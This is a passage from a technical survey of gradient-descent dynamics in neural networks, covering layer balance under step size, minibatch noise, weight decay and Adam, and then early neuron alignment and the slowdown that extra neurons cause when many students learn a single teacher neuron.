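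Balancing can be much stronger than the bound guarantees. Wang and colleagues started two ten-dimensional vectors at norms 18 and 0.09 and used the largest permitted step size, about 0.0122. The theorem guarantees a final distance ‖x − y‖ of at most 12.7, but the distance fell from 17.9986 to 0.0154. In other runs, the gap between the norms shrank when the step size was above 2 divided by the initial sharpness and hardly changed when it was below.

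They proved a similar convergence theorem for approximating a multiple of the identity matrix by a product xyᵀ. For factorising general matrices, they proved only that if gradient descent converges, its limit obeys a bound of the same form with an extra constant. They expected large steps to balance deep and nonlinear networks too, but did not prove this.

*Good regularity creates large learning rate implicit biases* (2023) describes a proof by Chen and Bruna that, with still larger steps, the scalar problem can settle into a cycle between two points with almost perfect balance. The error never vanishes on such a cycle, so by the one-step formula D keeps shrinking as long as |sg| stays below √2. However, according to *State-Dependent Lyapunov Analysis of Rank-1 Matrix Factorization* (2026), gradient descent does not converge to any minimum above a critical step size that depends on the starting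 weights, and the large-step dynamics are chaotic, with cycles of every length.

*Gradient Descent with Large Step Size Restores Symmetry in Deep Linear Networks* (2026) studies deep linear networks with several parallel pathways whose outputs are added together. It assumes that the layers within each pathway are already balanced and analyses how evenly the pathways contribute to the output. Near the minimum where they contribute equally, the error alternates in sign and the gap between pathways shrinks over every two steps, provided that the sharpness stays close to 2/s, a regime called the edge of stability. The result is local, and it is closer to a result about balance between neurons than about the imbalance of a single neuron. None of these theorems covers a ReLU network with many neurons.

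### Noise from minibatches

Because of minibatch noise, individual batches can still have a nonzero error after the average error reaches zero. Suppose the batch changes the error from g to g + ξ, where ξ is random with mean zero and variance σ². By the calculation above, the step multiplies D by 1 − s²(g + ξ)². At a minimum of the average loss, where g = 0, the imbalance shrinks by a fraction s²σ² per step on average.

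For example, suppose u = 2, v = 0.5, s = 0.1 and ξ = ±0.2. The noise moves u by 0.01 and v by 0.04, because the gradient for each weight is proportional to the other weight. Random noise increases both squared weights on average, but it increases the smaller one more because that weight moves further. D falls from 3.75 to 3.7485 for either sign of ξ.

Independent noise of equal size on both weights leaves the expected imbalance unchanged. For example, if each weight moves by ±0.02 at random, u² and v² both rise by 0.0004 on average. But D itself changes by up to about 0.1 in either direction at each step, so it follows a random walk. Minibatch noise doesn't cause this random walk. The loss on every example has the rescaling symmetry, so the first-order changes in u² and v² cancel in D for every batch.

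Ziyin, Li and Ueda (2025), in *Noise Balance and Stationary Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, proved a general version, which they call the law of balance. Let u and w now be vectors of weights of any dimension, with a rescaling symmetry between them that holds for the loss on every example. In a continuous-time model of SGD with batch size B,

d/dt (‖u‖² − ‖w‖²) = −T(uᵀC₁u − wᵀC₂w), where T = s/B.

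The matrices C₁ and C₂ describe how much the gradients vary between examples. The term uᵀC₁u is the total variance of the gradient for w, and wᵀC₂w is the total variance of the gradient for u. The drift stops when the two variances are equal. In the scalar case, |u² − w²| decays exponentially at a rate of T times the variance of ∂ℓ/∂(uw), where ℓ is the loss on one example. This matches the one-step calculation, since σ² is that variance divided by B.

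Equal noise means equal norms only in special cases, such as when C₁ and C₂ are the same multiple of the identity. A ReLU neuron shows how far apart the two can be. Suppose that a network with d standard Gaussian inputs and k outputs has learned its target function, and that the remaining errors are independent label noise of variance ρ² on each output. For a neuron with incoming weights w and outgoing weights a, the gradient for w has total variance ρ²‖a‖²d/2, and the gradient for a has total variance ρ²‖w‖²k/2. The two are equal when

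‖w‖²/‖a‖² = d/k.

For a neuron with 100 inputs and one output, SGD would push the incoming norm towards ten times the outgoing norm. If the neuron started with equal norms, gradient noise would unbalance it.

Ziyin and colleagues trained a ReLU network with 20 inputs, 20 outputs and noisy labels. The norms of the two layers became approximately equal, while the noise terms moved towards exact balance. Since d and k are equal here, the calculation above also predicts roughly equal norms. The experiment therefore supports the claim that SGD balances the noise terms, but it is a poor test of whether SGD equalises norms in general.

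For chains of scalar layers, Ginsburg had earlier found that SGD with suitably adapted steps multiplies the imbalance by about 1 − ks²σ² per step, where k depends on the weights. He took the noise variance to be proportional to 1/B − 1/N for batch size B and N training examples, so larger batches balance the layers more slowly and full-batch training removes the effect of noise. In continuous time, Ginsburg found that the imbalance stays constant. This differs from the law of balance because his equation drops every term of order s², whereas the stochastic equation of Ziyin and colleagues keeps the average second-order effect of the noise.

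A companion paper, *Parameter Symmetry and Noise Equilibrium of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Ziyin, Li and colleagues, 2024), proved that each family of rescaled weights has exactly one point where the drift stops, unless the drift is zero along the whole family. This point, the noise equilibrium, attracts the weights, although it can lie at infinity. The drift's speed is proportional to s/B. When this ratio is small, a network first fits the data and then drifts slowly along the minima, but when it is large, the weights stay near the noise equilibrium from early on. In a matrix factorisation experiment, SGD ended where the theory predicted, while gradient descent from the same start ended an order of magnitude away.

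If a network fits every training example exactly, the gradient on each example is zero, so the noise disappears and the imbalance stops changing. The 2024 paper treats this case as irrelevant to large language models, which train on more text than they can fit exactly. But much of the theory concerns interpolating networks, which do reach an exact fit. In these networks, noise can balance the weights only before the fit is complete.

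### Weight decay

Add the penalty (λ/2)(u² + v²) to the loss. Gradient flow becomes du/dt = −gv − λu and dv/dt = −gu − λv, so

dD/dt = 2u · du/dt − 2v · dv/dt = −2λ(u² − v²) = −2λD.

Hence D(t) = D(0) exp(−2λt), however the error changes. The same derivation works for ‖w‖² − a² in a ReLU neuron, because the contributions from the data cancel as before. In papers where the penalty is γ‖θ‖², without the factor of one half, the rate is 4γ.

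Marcotte and colleagues proved that weight decay turns every conservation law of gradient flow into a decaying version of itself. For laws that are quadratic in the weights, such as those for layers, linear networks and attention heads, the conserved quantity shrinks in proportion to exp(−2λt). The off-diagonal entries of an imbalance matrix also shrink at this rate.

Weight decay balances a neuron's weights only in combination with the data. On its own, it shrinks u and v by the same factor, which leaves their ratio unchanged. A neuron that is active on no training example therefore shrinks towards zero at its initial ratio. If the data require uv to stay near 1, the gradient of the data loss counteracts the shrinkage and adds more to the smaller weight. If λ is below 1, the flow ends at u = v and uv = 1 − λ, where the weights are exactly balanced but a small error remains.

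### How the three causes compare

In the scalar problem, a single formula contains all three effects. A step with error g, batch noise ξ and weight decay λ gives

D′ = D[(1 − sλ)² − s²(g + ξ)²].

| Cause | Fraction of D removed per step | What it needs | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finite steps | s²g² | a nonzero average error | when the average error vanishes, at sharpness of at most 2/s |
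| Minibatch noise | s²σ² on average | examples that disagree about the gradient | at D = 0, or earlier if every example is fitted |
| Weight decay | about 2sλ | an explicit penalty | at D = 0 |

With s = 0.1, λ = 0.0005 and σ² = 0.01, weight decay and noise each remove about 0.01% of the imbalance per step, so either alone would take about 6,900 steps to halve it. The finite step size removes 0.64% in the first step from u = 2 and v = 0.1, but only about 1% over the whole run, because the error shrinks towards zero. Only the unstable phase at large step sizes balances the weights within a few steps.

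Over a fixed training time (the step size s times the number of steps), weight decay has the same effect at any small s, while the effect of gradient noise is proportional to s/B, where B is the batch size. Outside the scalar problem, finite steps, noise and weight decay can also change the imbalance in different directions. Weight decay moves it towards zero, noise moves the weight norms towards the ratio at which the gradient variances match, and finite steps can move a turning neuron away from zero imbalance. With both noise and weight decay, the ratio settles between the values that each would produce alone.

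### Adam and measurements in real networks

Large language models are usually trained with Adam or AdamW rather than plain gradient descent. Adam divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of the gradient's typical size, so large and small gradients produce similar steps. This rescaling breaks the conservation law even in the limit of small steps. Marcotte and colleagues studied a simplified Adam that uses only the sign of each gradient. In numerical checks on factorisations UVᵀ, they found no conserved quantity except in the scalar case, where |u| − |v| stays constant instead of u² − v².

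This simplified Adam, starting from u = 2 and v = 0.1, raises both weights at the same speed until uv = 1. It ends near u = 2.33 and v = 0.43, with an imbalance of 5.24. Gradient flow from the same starting point keeps the imbalance at its initial value of 3.99. Both methods reduce the ratio u/v from 20, to 5.4 under the simplified Adam and to 4.2 under gradient flow.

*Same Function, Different Trajectory* (Kim, 2026) measured the norms of query and key matrices in released transformers. In Pythia 410M, a language model with public training checkpoints, the two norms started nearly equal but came to differ by a factor of up to about 6, mostly in deep layers. In Pythia 1B they stayed within about 4% of each other. In GPT-2 small, the query and key norms are within a factor of 1.25 of each other, while the value and output norms differ by up to a factor of 2.5. GPT-2's initial norms are not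 available, so it is unknown how much of this difference arose during training. In three ReLU transformers of 22 to 101 million parameters that Kim trained from scratch, the largest query-key norm ratio rose by roughly 15 to 22% over 29,500 steps.

So ordinary training of transformers does not reliably balance these pairs, and sometimes unbalances them. Kim tested larger imbalances by rescaling the query and key matrices of a 101-million-parameter model before training, which left its function unchanged but made the norm ratio in the deepest layer about 10,000. After 30,000 steps of AdamW with weight decay, the ratio was still about 20. The final perplexity, a measure of prediction error on text, was 23.28, against 22.88 without the rescaling. Resetting each pair to equal norms every 100 steps lowered the rescaled model's perplexity to 22.90. Without the initial rescaling, the same resetting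 made almost no difference, so the small imbalances that arose naturally in this model seem harmless.

Kim also proved why common optimisers respond to such rescaling. If a matrix is c times larger, its update must also be c times larger for the function to evolve in the same way. Gradient descent instead makes the update c times smaller, so it is too small by a factor of c². AdamW and Lion, an optimiser that uses only the signs of averaged gradients, leave the update about the same size, so it is too small by a factor of about c.

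AdamW applies weight decay directly to the weights, so Adam's rescaling of gradients doesn't affect it. For a scalar pair under the simplified Adam, this decay makes |u| − |v| shrink as exp(−λt). This can be slow. In one of Kim's runs, with a peak step size of 0.0003, a decay of 0.1 and 15,000 steps, it would shrink the difference by at most 36%.

AdamW may still produce another kind of balance. *Why Gradients Rapidly Increase Near the End of Training* (2025) argues that AdamW drives different layers towards the same ratio of gradient norm to weight norm, whereas Adam does not when the weight penalty is part of the gradient it rescales. The paper conjectures that this contributes to AdamW's better performance. This differs from layer balance because layers can have the same ratio but different weight norms.

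## How neurons turn and grow from small initial weights

Which way a neuron turns and how large it becomes compared with its neighbours both depend on the data and on whether training changes the outgoing weights. The neuron's imbalance does not determine its direction or its relative size.

### Separating direction from norm

Take one hidden neuron with incoming weights w and outgoing weight a, under gradient flow on the squared loss. Let

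G = (1/n) Σ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ)) xᵢ, summed over the examples with w · xᵢ > 0.

This vector is the pull of the data on the neuron. (It is the G of the previous section with the opposite sign, so it points towards smaller errors.) Gradient flow gives dw/dt = aG and da/dt = w · G. Now write w = ‖w‖u, where u has length 1. The part of aG along u changes the norm, and the part perpendicular to u changes the direction:

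d‖w‖/dt = a(u · G)

du/dt = (a/‖w‖)(G − (u · G)u).

Zhu and colleagues keep a at 1. If both layers train and the neuron starts with |a| = ‖w‖, the conservation law preserves this equality, so a = s‖w‖ with a sign s that never changes. The equations then become:

| | Only w trains, a = 1 | Both train, a = s‖w‖ |
|---|---|---|
| Change of direction, du/dt | (G − (u · G)u)/‖w‖ | s(G − (u · G)u) |
| Change of norm, d‖w‖/dt | u · G | s‖w‖(u · G) |

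When only the first layer trains, a neuron turns at a rate proportional to 1/‖w‖, and its norm grows at a rate that does not depend on ‖w‖. When both layers train, the turning rate does not depend on ‖w‖, and the norm grows at a rate proportional to ‖w‖.

Suppose that G is constant with length 1, that s = 1, and that w starts perpendicular to G. In both cases w moves along a straight line parallel to G, so its component perpendicular to G keeps its initial length. The norm must therefore grow about tenfold before the angle between w and G falls from 90° to 5.7°. A neuron that starts at norm 0.001 has turned this far by norm 0.01, when it still contributes very little to the output. Only the timing differs between the two cases:

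| | Only w trains | Both train |
|---|---|---|
| From norm 0.001: time to turn to 5.7° | 0.01 | 3.0 |
| From norm 0.001: time to reach norm 1 | 1.0 | 7.6 |
| From norm 0.000001: time to turn to 5.7° | 0.00001 | 3.0 |
| From norm 0.000001: time to reach norm 1 | 1.0 | 14.5 |

When both layers train, shrinking the initial weights doesn't change how long neurons take to turn, but it lengthens the time they take to grow by the logarithm of the reduction factor. *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* (2026) derives the same two timescales for linear networks. As the initial scale ρ goes to zero, the network's main directions begin to align with those of the target within a fixed time, but their sizes stay near zero until a time of about log(1/ρ). The loss hardly changes between these two times.

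*Alternating Gradient Flows* (Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues, 2025) gives a rule that covers other kinds of neuron. If a small neuron's effect on the loss scales as the norm of its trainable weights to the power κ, its direction changes at a rate proportional to the norm to the power κ − 2, and its norm changes at a rate proportional to the norm to the power κ − 1. A ReLU neuron has κ = 2 when both layers train. The paper assumes that κ is at least 2, but the same algebra with κ = 1 gives the case where only the first layer trains.

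The direction equation contains the factor a/‖w‖, so a neuron with |a| larger than ‖w‖ turns faster than a balanced one, and a neuron with |a| much smaller than ‖w‖ hardly turns at all. This fits the experiment by Kunin, Raventós and colleagues in which neurons lined up with the target directions only when the outgoing weights started larger.

### Why neurons gather around a few directions

While all the weights are small, f(xᵢ) is close to zero and the error on each example is close to −yᵢ. The pull is then approximately

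G = (1/n) Σ yᵢxᵢ, summed over the examples with w · xᵢ > 0.

G depends on the labels and on which examples activate the neuron, but not on the other neurons. Each example xᵢ divides the space of weight vectors into a half where it activates the neuron and a half where it does not. Together, the examples cut the space into sectors, and G is constant within each sector.

A neuron with a positive outgoing weight (a positive neuron, for short) turns towards G, and a negative neuron turns towards −G. If a positive neuron's sector contains the direction of G, the neuron can settle there. Otherwise it crosses into the next sector, where G is different. Equivalently, positive neurons climb the function

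C(u) = (1/n) Σ yᵢ ReLU(u · xᵢ)

on the unit sphere and negative neurons descend it. They gather at its local maxima and minima respectively.

Take three examples in the plane: x₁ = (1, 0) with label 3, x₂ = (1, 1) with label 3, and x₃ = (−2, 1) with label −3. The labels cancel the factor 1/3, so G is the sum of x₁, x₂ and −x₃ over the active examples. With angles measured anticlockwise from the first axis, there are six sectors:

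| Angle of w | Active examples | G | Angle of G |
|---|---|---|---|
| −90° to −45° | 1 | (1, 0) | 0° |
| −45° to 63.4° | 1, 2 | (2, 1) | 26.6° |
| 63.4° to 90° | 1, 2, 3 | (4, 0) | 0° |
| 90° to 135° | 2, 3 | (3, 0) | 0° |
| 135° to 243.4° | 3 | (2, −1) | −26.6° |
| 243.4° to 270° | none | (0, 0) | – |

Only the second sector contains its own G, so positive neurons gather only in the direction (2, 1). Only the fifth sector contains its own −G, so negative neurons gather in the direction (−2, 1). No example activates a neuron in the last sector, so it receives no gradient and never moves again.

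If the initial directions are uniformly random, about 68% of the positive neurons end up at (2, 1). The other 32% start in the inactive sector or rotate into it. Of the negative neurons, 60% reach (−2, 1) and 40% become inactive. A network with a million neurons would therefore have only two active directions at the end of this phase.

Other data can produce more directions, including some on the boundary between two sectors, where the pull on each side turns the neuron back towards the boundary.

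### From an idea to a theorem

The idea comes from Maennel, Bousquet and Gelly's *Gradient Descent Quantizes ReLU Network Features* (2018). They trained a 200-neuron network on five points, with inputs −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 and labels 1, 0, 1, 0 and 1. From small initial weights, the network usually learned to join neighbouring points with straight lines, whereas larger initial weights gave an irregular curve. During training, the kinks in the function (the inputs at which single neurons switch on or off) first moved together while the loss stayed roughly constant, and the loss fell only afterwards.

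Maennel and colleagues named the directions in which neurons gather extremal vectors. They argued that, as the initial weights shrink to zero, gradient flow can learn only finitely many functions from a given training set, however wide the network is. If the inputs are K points on a line, each of these functions has at most 2K + 1 kinks.

Part of their proof was informal, and the result covered only the limit as the initial weights go to zero. Min, Mallada and Vidal (2023) pointed out in *Early Neuron Alignment in Two-layer ReLU Networks with Small Initialization* that it did not bound the error of the approximation for small but nonzero weights, or the time that neurons need to align. Both matter because the approximation holds only for a time of order log(1/initial scale). If the neurons needed longer than that, the network's output would start to change the pull before they had aligned.

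Min and colleagues proved these bounds for two-class data in which inputs from the same class have positive inner products and inputs from different classes have negative ones. Let n be the number of examples, and let μ be the smallest cosine between two inputs after multiplying each by its label of +1 or −1. Within a time of order (log n)/√μ, every positive neuron is either active on exactly the positive examples or inactive on every example. The same holds for negative neurons and negative examples. However, the theorem requires initial weights that are exponentially small in n.

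Boursier and Flammarion (2025), in *Early Alignment in Two-Layer Networks Training is a Two-Edged Sword*, proved a version for much more general data. Gradient flow trains both layers of a network with m neurons and ReLU or leaky ReLU activation. The loss can be the squared or logistic loss, among others. The main assumptions are:

- Each neuron starts at λ/√m times a random draw of fixed size, with |a| at least as large as ‖w‖, and λ is below a threshold.
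- The training examples are independent draws from a continuous distribution, which rules out coincidences such as a G that lies exactly on the edge of its sector.
- The function C has no saddle points on the sphere, because neurons could linger near one for arbitrarily long. This always holds for inputs in the plane.
- A positive neuron must not start almost exactly opposite to its pull, or a negative one almost exactly along it, since such neurons turn very slowly at first. Also, any neuron whose incoming weights reach zero must stay there.

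The first assumption ensures that a keeps its sign. Let D be the length of the longest pull in any sector at zero output, and choose any ε between 0 and 1/3. The theorem describes the network up to the time

τ = ε ln(1/λ)/D.

Until τ, no outgoing weight grows by more than a factor of λ^(−2ε), so the outputs remain of order λ^(2−4ε) or smaller. At τ, every neuron that meets the last assumption is either inactive on all examples or aligned with an extremal vector. (On a boundary between sectors, it can also settle in a direction where the pull makes it shrink.)

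Boursier and Flammarion measure the alignment by the inner product of w/a with the pull, which is largest when w/a has length 1 and points along the pull. At τ, the inner product is below this maximum by at most order λ^(εg/D), where g is the length of the pull on that neuron. A small gap means that w/a points nearly along the pull and that ‖w‖ and |a| are nearly equal. With λ = 10⁻⁸ and ε = 1/4, the gap is at most of order 10⁻² for neurons with the strongest pull, when the outputs are still of order 10⁻⁸ (up to constants that depend on the data). Neurons with a weaker pull align less closely by the same time.

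The threshold for λ depends on the data but not on m, so the theorem also covers infinitely wide networks. For general data, it is unclear how the threshold scales with the number of examples or the input dimension. No general formula is known for the number of extremal vectors, though there is at most one per sector and usually far fewer. The theorem does not apply when only the first layer is trained.

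### When alignment prevents a fit

Early alignment can leave a network unable to fit its training data, even with unlimited neurons. Boursier and Flammarion demonstrate this with three examples that have a single input and labels 1.1, 0.1 and 0.8 at x = −0.75, −0.5 and 0.125. The neurons have biases, so each input is effectively the vector (x, 1). Two neurons are enough for an exact fit, for instance

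f(x) = ReLU(−4x − 1.9) + ReLU(6.4x).

A network of 200,000 neurons trained with λ = 0.001 for two million steps converged to the least-squares line, which predicts about 0.69, 0.67 and 0.64 at the three inputs.

All three labels are positive, and the three input vectors have positive inner products with one another. The only extremal vector is therefore the average of yᵢxᵢ. All the positive neurons turn to this direction or become inactive. The aligned neurons then grow together, but they are active on all three examples, so they can only fit a straight line to the data. At the least-squares line, a positive neuron active on just the first example could still reduce the loss, but no such neuron remains. Adding a negative neuron in any direction would increase the loss.

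Their theorem gives the same outcome for a range of similar three-point datasets, at every width and for every λ below a threshold that does not depend on the width. Maennel and colleagues had noticed that positive labels can leave only one direction, and regarded this as an artefact of infinitely small weights. They expected that with realistic small weights, some neurons would remain in every sector and become useful later, but the three-point theorem shows that this need not happen.

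If some neurons start with |a| smaller than ‖w‖, their outgoing weights can change sign during alignment, and enough variety survives for gradient flow to fit these three examples exactly. But an unbalanced start does not always prevent the failure. In another experiment, Boursier and Flammarion used ordinary Gaussian initial weights and 40 examples labelled by a teacher with eight neurons. The student ended up equivalent to a network of five neurons and missed two small bumps in the teacher's function, because no neurons remained in the sectors needed to learn them.

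This result does not conflict with earlier theorems guaranteeing that infinitely wide networks reach a global minimum, because those theorems assume either a differentiable activation or infinitely many examples. Boursier and Flammarion later proved that, for data from a linear model, a network that fits the training data poorly can still predict well.

Neurons that remain small can sometimes align again. Town and colleagues show this for orthogonal training inputs. When one neuron grows, it reduces the errors on the examples that activate it, which changes the pull on the neurons that are still small. These turn to new directions while their norms hardly change. In the three-point example, by contrast, all the useful neurons grow at the same time, so none remain small.

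### Dividing the norm among aligned neurons

Alignment does not determine how large each neuron becomes, because neurons with the same direction can divide their combined output evenly or unevenly without changing the loss.

Two neurons with the same direction are active on the same examples, so they have the same G. If only the first layer trains, their norms grow at the same rate, so the difference between them stays constant while they share a direction. If both layers train and the neurons are balanced and have the same sign, the ratio of their norms stays constant instead. For example, suppose two positive neurons start at norms 0.01 and 0.02 and grow along G. When the larger reaches norm 1, the smaller is at 0.99 if only the first layer trains, and at 0.5 if both layers train.

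A neuron's initial direction also affects how much it grows when both layers train. Suppose two neurons start at norm 0.001, one along a constant G and the other perpendicular to it. If only the first layer trains, their norms are almost equal by the time they reach 1. If both layers train, the neuron that started along G ends up with twice the norm of the other, because the other had to turn before it could grow at the full rate. The contribution a‖w‖ of the neuron that started along G is then four times as large.

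Tsikouras, Pantis and colleagues (2026) proved in *SGD Selects Initialization-Dependent Representation in Overparameterized ReLU Networks* that this effect can last until the network fits its target. They train both layers with SGD, one example at a time, on a linear target with Gaussian inputs. Averaged over these inputs, the target's pull is the same for every w, so there are no sectors. With four or more neurons, infinitely many exact fits include neurons that point in neither the target direction nor its opposite. But from small enough weights, SGD brings every neuron close to one of these two directions.

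By the end of the alignment phase, each neuron's |a|‖w‖ is nearly proportional to (|a₀| + b₀)², where a₀ is its initial outgoing weight and b₀ is the initial component of w towards the direction it will take. Each neuron's share of the total then stays almost fixed while the network grows to fit the target. If groups of neurons align with different directions and grow at different rates along them, exponential growth can make the groups much more unequal, until one dominates.

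When G changes direction, aligned neurons stay together if both layers train, because balanced neurons with the same sign and direction turn at the same rate, whatever their norms. If only the first layer trains, neurons with smaller norms turn faster, so aligned neurons separate. Proofs for this case therefore have to track the small remaining angles as well as the norms, which they do in three phases.

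## Many neurons learning one target neuron

When only the first layer trains, student neurons that learn the same teacher grow to similar norms even if their starting norms differ. Xu and Du (2023) proved this in *Over-Parameterization Exponentially Slows Down Gradient Descent for Learning a Single Neuron* for m students and one teacher v, in the Gaussian setting of the first section with every outgoing weight fixed at 1. The students start from independent Gaussian weights with a small standard deviation σ. They also proved that gradient descent still reaches an exact fit, but that the loss approaches zero far more slowly with two or more students than with one. The similar norms and the slow convergence both follow from the fact, explained in the previous section, that the differences between aligned neurons hardly change when only the first layer trains.

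### The gradient for Gaussian inputs

The gradient for student i is minus the pull of the data, G, from the previous section, averaged over Gaussian inputs instead of training examples. Each student adds its output to the error and the teacher subtracts its own. For standard Gaussian inputs, a neuron u at an angle θ from wᵢ contributes

[(π − θ)u + ‖u‖ sin θ · w̄ᵢ]/(2π), where w̄ᵢ = wᵢ/‖wᵢ‖.

At θ = 0°, both neurons are active on the same half of the inputs and the contribution is u/2. At θ = 180°, they are never active together and the contribution is zero. At θ = 90°, the contribution is u/4 plus a vector of length 0.16‖u‖ along wᵢ.

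Adding the students' contributions and subtracting the teacher's gives the closed form, which Xu and Du take from earlier work by Safran and Shamir:

∇ᵢL = ½(Σⱼ wⱼ − v) + (1/2π)[(Σⱼ ‖wⱼ‖ sin θᵢⱼ − ‖v‖ sin θᵢ)w̄ᵢ − Σⱼ θᵢⱼwⱼ + θᵢv].

Here θᵢⱼ is the angle between students i and j, and θᵢ is the angle between student i and the teacher. The first term would be the whole gradient if all the neurons were active on the same inputs. The terms θᵢⱼwⱼ and θᵢv correct for inputs that activate only one of the two neurons. The sine terms lie along wᵢ, so they change its norm but not its direction.

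### Why the norms even out

If all the students point along v, every angle is zero and only the first term remains. It is the same for every student. Let hᵢ be the length of the projection of wᵢ on v, and let H = ‖v‖ − Σⱼ hⱼ be the gap that the students still have to close. Under gradient flow,

dhᵢ/dt = H/2 and dH/dt = −mH/2.

Each student's projection grows at a rate equal to half the remaining gap, regardless of the projection's own size. With m students, the gap therefore shrinks as exp(−mt/2), and each student closes an equal share of it.

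Suppose four aligned students have norms 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04, and the teacher has ‖v‖ = 1. The initial gap is 0.9, so each student gains 0.225, and they end at 0.235, 0.245, 0.255 and 0.265. Successive norms still differ by 0.01, but the ratio of the largest to the smallest has fallen from 4 to 1.13. If all four norms had started ten times smaller, the final ratio would have been 1.012.

Between-neuron balance arises here because the students start small and then all gain the same amount. Training does not push their norms towards each other. Two aligned students that start with norms of 0.1 and 0.6 end at 0.25 and 0.75, which is still a ratio of 3. This between-neuron balance does not require within-neuron balance. With outgoing weights of 1 and final norms near 0.25, each of the four students has an imbalance of about −0.94.

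### From random directions to aligned students

Randomly initialised students do not start aligned with the teacher, so the proof has to show that they turn towards it before they grow, and then stay aligned. The proof uses randomness only to establish that, in high dimensions, with high probability, every initial norm is again between σ√d/2 and 2σ√d and every angle to the teacher is between 60° and 120°.

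In the first phase the students are so small that their own contributions to the gradient are negligible. Student i then moves in the direction

(π − θᵢ)v + ‖v‖ sin θᵢ · w̄ᵢ.

The component along v turns each student towards the teacher, and as in the previous section, students with smaller norms turn faster. A student's norm never falls during this phase, even if the student starts at 120° to the teacher. After a time of order ε²/m, where ε is a small tolerance, every student is within 4ε radians of the teacher's direction, and the norms are still at most of order ε²‖v‖/m.

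The first phase also produces the first form of balance, in which all the students' projections are within a factor of 2 of one another. The angles are small after the first fiftieth of the phase, and from then on each projection grows at a rate within 10% of H/2. If S is the growth that a rate of exactly H/2 would give over the rest of the phase, each projection grows by between 0.9S and 1.1S. Each was at most 0.2S in size when this growth began, so all of them end between 0.7S and 1.3S.

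In the second phase the students grow until they nearly match the teacher. They are now large enough to affect each other, and a student can turn away from v because of its neighbours. How fast it turns depends on ‖wⱼ‖/‖wᵢ‖, so a tiny student among large ones would be at risk. Balance removes this risk, but balance in turn depends on small angles, because only aligned students grow at similar rates. Xu and Du handle the circularity by proving four bounds together:

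- The projections stay within a factor of 2 of one another.
- The gap H stays between two exponentially shrinking bounds, up to a small error.
- Every projection stays between σ√d/4 and 2‖v‖/m.
- Every angle stays below a second tolerance, ε₂.

If all four hold up to one step, they also hold at the next. For example, small angles and a gap that is still large enough keep every growth rate between 2/3 and 4/3 of H/2. The fastest student then grows at most twice as fast as the slowest, which preserves the factor of 2.

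The angles are the hardest part. The bound on how quickly one angle can grow involves all the others, so Xu and Du track the sum V = Σᵢ sin²(θᵢ/2) instead. Apart from a small error due to the finite step size η, V grows by at most a factor of 1 + 10mη per step, so it can grow by a factor of about (36ε₂)⁻¹⁰ over the whole phase. The first phase therefore has to make the angles much smaller than ε₂, which it can do if the initial weights are small enough.

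### The last phase and why balance matters in it

After the second phase every norm lies between ‖v‖/(3m) and 3‖v‖/m, and the loss is small. The gap H no longer dominates the gradient, so the proof needs another way to show that the loss keeps falling. Xu and Du prove that

‖∇L‖ ≥ cL^(2/3),

where c is of order m^(−2/3)‖v‖^(−1/3).

The power 2/3 comes from the geometry of a slightly tilted student, which is active on a thin wedge of inputs that do not activate the teacher. No other student can cancel its output on the wedge, because all the outgoing weights are positive. The wedge contains a fraction of the inputs proportional to θᵢ, and the student's squared output there is of order ‖wᵢ‖²θᵢ². The loss is therefore at least of order ‖wᵢ‖²θᵢ³, so a loss of L limits the angles to order L^(1/3).

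One exact fit divides v among the students in proportion to their current projections. The angles are of order L^(1/3), so the students' distance from this fit is too. Xu and Du also show that the inner product of the gradient with the displacement from the fit is at least L. The gradient's length is at least this inner product divided by the distance, so it is at least of order L^(2/3).

Each step of gradient descent lowers the loss by at least η‖∇L‖²/2, and hence by at least a constant times ηL^(4/3). It follows that L^(−1/3) rises by at least a fixed amount per step. After T steps of the last phase the loss is at most of order

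m⁴‖v‖²/(ηT)³.

This argument assumes that the curvature of the loss is bounded, but some entries of the Hessian grow like ‖v‖/‖wᵢ‖ as a student wᵢ approaches zero. For example, two students of length 0.001 that point in opposite directions are only 0.002 apart, but they are active on opposite halves of the inputs and receive very different gradients. Balance prevents this by keeping the norms away from zero. As long as every norm stays between ‖v‖/(4m) and 4‖v‖/m, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian is at most of order m², so a step size of order 1/m² is small enough for this phase.

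The norms stay in that range because the weights move only a short distance in the last phase. Under gradient flow, moving the weights by a small distance ds lowers the loss by ‖∇L‖ds, which is at least cL^(2/3)ds. From a point with loss L, the weights can therefore travel at most 3L^(1/3)/c before the loss reaches zero. If the last phase starts with a small enough loss, this is too short for any student to leave the range. Xu and Du prove a similar bound for finite steps.

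An earlier proof by Zhou, Ge and Jin compared the students with an arbitrary exact fit, which could be far away. It showed only that the gradient is at least of order L and that the loss is of order 1/T. This gradient bound does not limit the distance travelled, because the integral of 1/L diverges as L goes to zero. Zhou and colleagues changed the network to avoid the trouble near zero, whereas Xu and Du show that gradient descent keeps the students away from zero in the original network.

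### The price of extra neurons

Yehudai and Shamir proved that a single student neuron learns the teacher exponentially fast. Xu and Du prove that with two or more students, the loss under gradient flow cannot fall faster than order t⁻³, except from special starting points that random initialisation almost never produces. This lower bound matches the upper bound, so the loss falls at order t⁻³.

Two students that are mirror images of each other show where the slowness comes from. Let ‖v‖ = 1, and let the students be v/2 + z and v/2 − z, where z is perpendicular to v. Their sum is exactly v, so their errors cancel on every input that activates both of them. Errors remain only in the thin wedges where one student is active and the other is not. For small z, the closed-form gradient gives

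d‖z‖/dt ≈ −(2/π)‖z‖²,

so ‖z‖ falls like π/(2t) and the loss like π²/(6t³). A single student at v + z instead makes an error proportional to z on half of all inputs. Its deviation shrinks at a rate proportional to ‖z‖ rather than ‖z‖², and its loss falls like exp(−t).

| Fall in the loss | Time for one student | Time for the mirror pair |
|---|---|---|
| From 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁹ | 6.9 | about 1,060 |
| From 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻¹² | 6.9 | about 10,600 |

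The pair reaches a loss of 10⁻⁶ at a time of about 118. The slowdown is therefore severe for an extremely accurate fit but matters much less for a moderately accurate one.

To extend the lower bound to any number of students, let zᵢ be the part of wᵢ perpendicular to v, and let Z be the sum of the distances ‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖ over all pairs. The term ½(Σⱼ wⱼ − v) in the gradient is the same for every student, so it drops out of each difference. What remains is at most of order ‖v‖θ², where θ is the largest angle between a student and the teacher. Since θ is at most a constant times Z, the sum can shrink no faster than

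dZ/dt = −KZ²

for some constant K. This means that 1/Z grows at most linearly with time, so Z is at least of order 1/t. By the wedge argument, the loss is at least of order Z³, and hence of order t⁻³. With one student there are no pairs and Z is zero, so nothing slows the descent.

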